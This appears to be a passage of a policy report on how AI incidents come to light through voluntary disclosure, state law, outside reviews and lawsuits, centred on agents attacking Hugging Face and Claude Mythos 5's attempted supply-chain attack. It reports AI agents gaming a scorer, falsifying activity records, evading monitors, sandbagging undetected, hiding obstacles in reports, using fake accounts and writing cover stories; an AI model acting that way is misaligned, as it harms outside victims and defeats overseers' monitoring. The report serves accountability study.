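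This makes the quick announcement of July 21 weaker evidence for voluntary disclosure than it first appears. To its credit, OpenAI published within a day of linking the attack to its agents, before it had finished investigating. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by staying silent. It faced no such pressure in May, when only its own staff knew.

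### Did California's law apply?

SB 53 defines four categories of critical safety incident. Only the one on models that deceive their developer could apply, because the others require kinds of harm that didn't happen here. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) splits that category into three elements, and an incident must meet all three.

First, the model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to undermine its controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But they may just have used every means available to solve the task, and in July the public had no evidence on whether they had tried to hide their actions.

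Some evidence came in August, when METR and Redwood reported that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the activity records the two groups examined, so that a record showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases they found were small experiments. The agents always said they did this to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check the records for cheating. OpenAI ran the scorer, so a lawyer could argue that fooling it meant deceiving OpenAI. Another could reply that the agents were cheating on a test and did not care what OpenAI's staff thought.

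Second, the deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. Their reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception, and nothing in it called for an attack on a real company.

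The third element, that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the harm it could do. They also think an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute.

But there is a reasonable case that the incident did reveal something material about catastrophic risk. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the potential harm is large enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that current capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents. Those statements would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue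 that the incident was immaterial.

The timing is also a problem. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, it had until August 4 to file a report, but the best evidence on deception came out three weeks after that deadline. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes companies establish facts before reporting, even though the purpose of a report is to bring those facts out. New York and Illinois have copied the definition but set 72-hour deadlines, which would have left OpenAI even less time to work out whether the definition applied.

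At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. An agency spokesperson later told the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local that lawmakers never meant the law to cover "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company.

That defense is partly fair, because an emergency office has little use for a report every time someone steals a password from an AI company. But the legislators were asking about a developer's own models attacking another business without instructions, and a rule could cover that without covering ordinary breaches. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to the incident. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, which gave him an incentive to think so. More surprisingly,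 OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed the earlier bill, have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether a year had no incidents or companies failed to report them.

Even a mandatory report might have added little, because OpenAI's public account of July 21 already contained more than the few basic facts SB 53 requires.

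### What the outside review could examine

Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to carry out the review. The published review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), includes its terms. It covered the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the data dated from July 7 or later. The review therefore left out the May warnings and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19.

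The reviewers agreed to answer seven questions. These concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to the behavior. OpenAI requested the last one. The reviewers agreed not to examine:

- How well OpenAI's safeguards worked.
- How far the security breach extended.
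- How well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to fix the problems.
- Whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern.
- How it arose in training.
- Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the review. The reviewers kept the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They reported that the only important redactions were the ones they noted, one of which concerned how the main model was trained. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

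In a footnote to the PDF edition, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few reviewers would admit this, and the admission shows the pressure on anyone whose access depends on the company under review.

Within those limits, OpenAI was quite generous. It first planned a two-day review on its premises, using about 285 records it had selected. When the reviewers pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and provided 1,196 records chosen by a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. The reviewers revised their report substantially as a result. But there was far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.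 They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Until then, people had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had first said that the models were looking for the answers to their test, but the reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Many joined even though they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

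OpenAI's own documents revealed more about what its staff had known than the review did, because the reviewers had agreed not to ask. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day says they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

Neither document explains who saw the warnings in May, whom they told, or why the information didn't reach the people responsible for incident response. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing those processes.

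### What investigators have obtained

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August. A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI that month (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta served the company with a subpoena at the end of September. His office described it as part of an investigation of incidents involving OpenAI's models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), so the inquiry had grown beyond Hugging Face.

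Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The state argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The state says OpenAI then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

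These are allegations, and the number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control. Eighty attempts to reach a blocked website would be much less alarming than eighty break-ins. A company spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles OpenAI out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

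As of September, members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", Mission Local reported. A request from individual members, unlike a committee subpoena, carries no legal penalty if a company declines.

### Who revealed the other incidents

Testers, companies and journalists brought other incidents to light. The UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 while testing OpenAI's models, and stopped the activity within about an hour. The next day Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, reported another incident to the company. OpenAI later published accounts of both. Anthropic and Meta announced that their agents had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and Google disclosed its Gemini incidents after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.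 According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents either.

### What each channel delivered

Publication gave outsiders by far the most information, and soonest. It also let OpenAI control the timing and, through its agreement with the reviewers, many of the questions. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about its agent's breach of the Medicare portal, so a prompt announcement in one case is weak evidence that the company will be prompt in the next.

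Reporting to regulators is harder to judge. California officials thought the state didn't require a report. The EU received a notice, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone there learned anything new from it or acted on it. GovAI says the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

Legal compulsion was the slowest way to get information from OpenAI. The state sued almost four months after the company's first announcement, and the two sides still disagree about what OpenAI must hand over. But the state could ask about the full range of incidents, which the outside reviewers had agreed not to examine. The state has also used OpenAI's publications, including an October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Other developers' lawyers may well conclude from this that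 it's safer to publish less.

Publishing the July accounts also had the benefit of public scrutiny, which a confidential report could not have provided. Arnold and Llerena describe academics, skeptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors examining the accounts and working out what was missing. One question Arnold and Llerena collected was whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, and in August OpenAI acknowledged that it had.

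Soon after OpenAI's announcement, METR publicly called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave, The Decoder reported. Six of the seven questions in the later review closely resemble ones METR had already published. Three other topics from METR's public proposal fell outside the agreement with OpenAI: whether there was a broader pattern, how the behavior arose in training, and whether the agents would have gone further. Anyone can compare the two lists because METR published its proposal first.

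## What do developers publish by choice?

OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had gone public. Most voluntary disclosure instead comes in the system cards that companies publish with new models. California's law now requires some of their contents, but leading developers published cards before the law existed and still include far more than they have to.

### How a system card is made

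The developer runs most of the tests, writes the system card and decides what goes in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on September 3, compares the model's most dangerous abilities with thresholds in the company's frontier AI framework. Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also tested whether people could jailbreak the model, how it handled health questions, how often it made things up, and whether it obeyed restrictions. One test simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

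Outside evaluators play a small part. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested Astra's alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The institute also tested Astra's monitorability, or how easily someone watching the model could catch it misbehaving. Going by the table of contents, their evaluations fill about four pages, while OpenAI's own work on the same two subjects fills nearly fifty.

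Evaluators can get access to models that the public doesn't have. For a later study of eight models, the institute had access to their full chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) and ran them without the software that normally blocks hacking requests. But evaluators have little control over what happens to their findings. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen, but dispute how severe flaws are and decide on their own when to update their safeguards.

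A developer can also change a card after publishing it. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the card's alignment chapter to explain which tests it had built after training the model. It also expanded the limitations, adding that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. That caveat was important enough to include at release, though OpenAI did record the change in a public log.

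Even if SB 53 covers Astra, OpenAI could have published much less. The chapters on health and made-up facts have little to do with the summary of catastrophic risk that the law requires, and OpenAI could have dropped most of the test-by-test detail from the other chapters.

### What OpenAI admitted about GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a whole section on "blocker deception", a model's failure to admit that something has blocked its work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews system cards at length, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the highlights that OpenAI chose for this one. Several are unflattering:

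- Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work.
- Their resistance to jailbreaks got worse, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.
- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was in a test.
- In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

No law clearly required OpenAI to publish any of these. The first is the easiest case, because a coding assistant that fails to mention a missing file is a nuisance rather than a catastrophic risk. The last is more arguable, because California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. If OpenAI relied on the monitoring results in its risk assessment, it may have had to summarize them, though a sentence or two would probably have been enough.

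OpenAI also says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that new instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially cut the omissions. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but doubts that the company's precautions would be enough when they were needed most.

The admissions about testing and monitoring also make the rest of the card less reassuring. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in actual use. Both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes even this as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

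A company also chooses what to emphasize. In its September overview, OpenAI listed the seven most important things to know about the safety of GPT-6 Astra's launch. Five were improvements, and one was the jump in hacking ability, which OpenAI presented together with its new protections. Only the fifth item, that the model had become harder to monitor, was plainly bad news about safety. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. Someone reading only the headings would have learned that monitorability had "decreased", but not what that meant.

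### What a card can miss

Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the company called it the best-aligned model it had made and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Even a card this long and frank can still be incomplete, because a developer can only report what its tests detect.

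In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. An evaluation partner had told the models they had no internet access but had left it on by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

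The company also withdrew part of what it had told the public in July. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and thought the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic partly blamed the mistake on its wish to disclose quickly. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had also missed one of the four incidents. A later search of 481 million found nothing else as severe. An early warning seems worthwhile even if it needs correcting six weeks later, but people who read only the first account got too favorable a picture.

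Anthropic promised to set up a regular process, outside system cards, for publishing what it learns about its models, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. The value of this promise depends on the criteria, because vague ones would still leave the company choosing case by case what to publish.

### Outside readers of redacted documents

A reader of a redacted report can't tell whether the company removed the name of a pathogen or an embarrassing result. One remedy is to let an outsider read the full report and comment publicly on the redactions.

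In October 2025, METR reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and praised the company for its openness about what it had redacted. METR could judge whether the argument held up and whether the redactions hid anything important. But because Anthropic had assembled the evidence and METR only critiqued its argument, METR was in a much weaker position to confirm that the report included everything relevant.

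The Hugging Face review gave METR and Redwood Research a similar right to comment on redactions, but within a narrow scope. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its own four incidents looks broader. According to Anthropic, METR may read records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic said it would give METR as much time as METR thought it needed.

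### Two accounts of one British test

Mythos 5 was also involved in the incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed on July 28. AISI had asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately turned on and the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people would install. It submitted malicious code to a real project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The attack failed, and AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

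The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23 that agree on the basic facts. In August the institute had reported unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine bad runs out of 43 to Mythos 5, which fits the institute's total. Anthropic called the model's behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

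The institute's main contribution was to test the excuse Mythos 5 gave during the attack, that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation that could not harm anyone. They stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its summary of its work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let it continue or asked it directly about what it was doing.

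With about four such edits, Mythos 5 would usually answer that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed the maintainer was simulated, the extra evidence should have stopped it much sooner. Järviniemi and colleagues think the results support "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with its task.

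The institute could also compare models from different companies. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognized simulations too readily for them to trust the results. The comparison makes it hard to believe that the problem was a misconfigured test at one company, as a reader of Anthropic's July statement could have concluded.

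The two investigations differ on why newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this awareness explains part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic, in its September assessment of the earlier incidents, thought changes to its training had caused the decline in biased reasoning, and offered some evidence. Both could be true, but a customer deciding whether to trust the newer models would want to know how much each contributed.

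Both investigators had a stake in the findings, since Anthropic made the model and the institute designed the test. The Record quotes the institute as admitting that its own "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had partly enabled the behavior. The two also worked closely together. A few researchers on each side could read the unredacted records, and a larger group could read redacted versions. The institute is giving METR access for an independent review. The institute could not determine whether Mythos 5's training had caused the gap between the model's answers and its actions, because that would have required detailed information about the training process.

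### How open the companies are

Academic researchers, many of them at Stanford, produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on whether they disclose specific facts about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the drop may overstate how much more secretive developers became. The index also covers much more than safety, so a company could earn points for describing its training data while withholding an alarming test result.

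A panel of outside experts grades companies' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Between the two 2025 editions, Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, OpenAI's rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind's rose from C− to C. In the Summer 2026 edition, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, all three got a C+ for risk assessment, while Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) got a D−. The index defines a C+ in that category partly as "little external input". The grades are useful for comparing companies, but a panel's standard for a C+ can change between editions.

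In a late 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### Why publish bad news at all?

Developers can learn from the safety findings that others publish. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic recreated parts of it as a test for its own models. Anthropic also released the full record of Mythos 5's PyPI attack so that others could build on its analysis. This exchange benefits the developers involved, and they would think less of a company that used others' findings but shared none of its own.

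Publishing probably helps with hiring too, since many safety researchers come from academic fields and want credit for their work. It also helps a company's reputation, because customers have more reason to believe the reassuring parts of a system card if it contains some bad news.

Publishing can also help a developer politically. A developer that publishes a lot can argue that it doesn't need a law to make it do so, and bad news can support a policy the company already favors. Anthropic, for example, cites the difficulty of catching such behavior before release as one reason for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development.

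Anthropic lets anyone report a jailbreak that makes Claude Fable 5 help with hacking, and lets researchers publish the finding once they and the company have agreed on timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic set up this program after the US government had reportedly forced it to suspend the model over its hacking abilities. Anthropic's program for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is much more secretive. They think outside pressure explains the contrast better than the severity of the risks does. That may be a little unfair, because a method for extracting weapons instructions is worse to publish than many hacking tricks. But that difference doesn't explain why researchers should stay silent after the company has fixed the flaw.

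### What stays unpublished

Companies have sometimes released a model first and published its card later, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later, telling TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on labels that the companies apply themselves. California has since taken away that choice, but only for models above its computing threshold.

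Companies can also revise their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that stopping on its own wouldn't have helped anyone. The same revision introduced regular public risk reports.

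Developers' promises to warn governments also vary. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had pledged to notify the US government if a model needed more than a specified level of protection. Google said only that it would "aim to share" relevant information about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

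Confidentiality agreements keep outsiders' findings private too. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers who find ways to extract information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but first require them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications." Anthropic's bars participants from discussing even fixed flaws without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. They accept that publishing a working jailbreak before the company can fix it would be dangerous, but propose that researchers be free to describe their findings in general terms afterwards, and to tell governments.

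Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google says such problems take long-term work across several disciplines to fix, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

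The public knows least about models that companies haven't released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

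Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, a lot for a story like this, but they were anonymous and readers can't examine the tests they described. OpenAI's published findings make the account more plausible, because two consecutive released models had become better at evading monitors. But "difficult to control" could mean anything from a model that ignores instructions to one that repeatedly breaks out of its test environment.

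Developers have been much quicker to publish what their unreleased models can achieve than to publish safety findings about them. In November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased version of Claude. Anyone can study the proof, but no law requires Anthropic to publish a safety assessment of the model.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed early training of one recent model to allow more security work. In the replies that Mills quotes, the companies don't dispute that they have models they can't yet release safely, and they give no test results.

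## What comes out through lawsuits?

Anthropic and OpenAI can decline to give a journalist the test results for their unreleased models, but they can't so easily refuse someone who is suing them and can use discovery. However, the parties to the lawsuit see far more of the evidence than the public does, and regulators usually see no more than the public.

### One document's path through a lawsuit

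Suppose an engineer at an AI company writes to colleagues that a safeguard for suicidal users stops working in long conversations. The company releases the model anyway, someone is harmed, and the family sues. The rules described below are federal, but the state courts handling many of the suits against OpenAI work in much the same way.

The family doesn't have the engineer's message yet and may not know it exists. The company will usually ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they amount to a plausible legal claim, so the family needs a fairly specific account of what the company did wrong before it can see the company's files. Some cases fail at this stage. A federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI in June 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to take the secrets,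 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). OpenAI is seeking the same result in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. But in an earlier case against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, the judge let most of the claims proceed, according to Watwe's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At this stage, the public and regulators can read the complaint, which contains only what the family already knew or suspected.

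If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side can request documents from the other and question witnesses under oath in depositions before trial. A request must be relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, so the judge weighs the value of the evidence and the stakes against the cost of producing it. A request for the engineer's message would easily pass both tests, but a request for messages about the company's next model might not. In a copyright case in 2024, OpenAI resisted producing documents about models still in development, calling the request burdensome and the documents irrelevant, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Discovery may therefore miss the models that the public knows least about.

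Proportional requests can still be very large. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT logs, with users' identities removed, to news organizations suing it over copyright. The judge then refused to reconsider, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang denies OpenAI’s reconsideration of ruling* (2025). In January 2026 a district judge upheld the order, finding that the magistrate had considered users' privacy enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). But the two sides in a lawsuit exchange documents directly, without filing them in court, so neither the public nor regulators see them at this stage.

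The company can withhold privileged documents. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and a related rule covers material a company prepares because it expects to be sued. Neither protects the underlying facts, and the engineer's message doesn't become privileged just because someone copied in a lawyer. Investigations after an accident are harder to classify, since lawyers often commission them. After its 2019 data breach, the bank Capital One tried to withhold a report by the security firm Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to produce it, reasoning that Mandiant would have written much the same report even if nobody had sued.

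By now the family's lawyers have the message, but they probably can't show it to anyone outside the case. A judge can issue a protective order for good cause, and in large cases the two sides usually agree on one. The company then decides, at least initially, which documents to mark confidential. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from publishing what it had learned through discovery in a suit against it. A lawyer who learns that a dangerous fault has not been fixed may therefore be unable to warn a regulator unless the order has an exception. The regulator could demand the same message from the company, but it would have to know to ask for it.

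The message is most likely to become public when a lawyer files it with the court, for example to show that the case deserves a trial. In 1978 the Supreme Court recognized the public's general right to inspect and copy court records, which lets people check how judges reach their decisions. In federal courts in California and other western states, a company needs "compelling reasons" to seal a document that bears on the merits of a case. For a document in a side dispute, such as one over discovery, good cause is usually enough.

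Testimony and exhibits at trial are normally public, but very few civil cases reach trial, and many settle. A company that expects an embarrassing trial has good reason to pay, and the family, which may need the money and has no duty to inform the public, often agrees to stay silent in return. Documents that nobody filed with the court stay confidential, and many protective orders require the lawyers to return or destroy them. Even other parties to the same lawsuit may not learn the settlement terms. Musk's company SpaceXAI sued Apple and OpenAI, then settled with Apple in 2026. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that a judge refused to let OpenAI see the agreement.

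### The Tumbler Ridge chats

A ruling of December 3, 2026 shows how a judge decides what to unseal. That February, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, but the shooter opened another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told the community he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California, and OpenAI wanted to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret.

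According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI tried to keep the conversations secret by citing the continuing police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and a US law that prohibits disclosing users' electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments. The police hadn't asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Nobody from British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month, and OpenAI hadn't shown that the US law applies to ChatGPT.

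Corley ordered the release of most of the logs on December 8. The order excludes conversations with tactical advice or guidance on making explosives and other weapons, which the plaintiffs had asked to redact. The two sides have 14 days to propose a narrow way of sealing those conversations. But Corley refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the case.

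This is a sensible way to handle an information hazard, because it keeps the instructions secret while letting the public see how the chatbot treated the person asking for them. Openness was also unusually easy for Corley to justify, because *Mother Jones* had already published accounts of many of the conversations. An internal document that nobody had leaked might have been easier to seal.

The logs will show what ChatGPT told the shooter. They won't necessarily show what OpenAI's staff thought when they banned the account, or why they decided against calling the police. Those questions are more important to establishing what the company knew, and the families will probably need internal messages and depositions to answer them.

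### What an attorney general can demand

Many states let the attorney general demand a company's documents or testimony while investigating a possible violation, often of consumer protection law, without first filing a lawsuit and surviving a motion to dismiss. The demand generally has to be reasonably relevant to a lawful investigation, but the office doesn't need to show that the company did anything wrong. This power is therefore better suited than a private suit to a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet, provided the danger might involve a breach of some law.

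These demands can also cover much more detail than the incident reports that state AI laws require. An attorney general can ask for the logs, test results and internal messages behind a developer's short statement of what happened. The company can ask a court to narrow the demand. It can also hand over less than the state wanted and wait for the state to go to court, as California accuses OpenAI of doing.

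State laws often keep the results of an attorney general's investigation confidential unless the office uses them in a case. If the office closes an investigation quietly, the public may never learn what it found. Criminal investigations are usually even more secret. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI by the spring of 2026. The state brought its civil suit later, in June.

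Once an attorney general sues, the complaint may reveal part of what the investigation found. California's allegation that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times reached the public this way. Settlements with attorneys general are also more likely to be made public than settlements of private lawsuits, partly because elected officials want credit for them.

### What the suits against OpenAI have revealed

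OpenAI has faced more of these lawsuits than any other AI developer, but they have produced few new facts under oath about its safety practices, and no verdict on whether those practices were adequate.

| Lawsuit | Main allegation | Evidence the public has seen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | OpenAI betrayed its charitable mission | Internal documents and sworn testimony at trial | Jury rejected the suit in May 2026 |
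| *Raine v. OpenAI* and related California cases | ChatGPT was unsafe and OpenAI failed to warn users | Parts of users' chats; documents OpenAI had published | Pending |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI was negligent | Leaked chats; most of the logs due on December 8 | Pending |
| Suits by Florida and eight other states | OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety | OpenAI's public statements; whistleblowers' accounts | Pending |

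#### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and was its main early funder. In 2024 he sued Altman, Microsoft, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI insiders, including co-founder Ilya Sutskever and former director Helen Toner, to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

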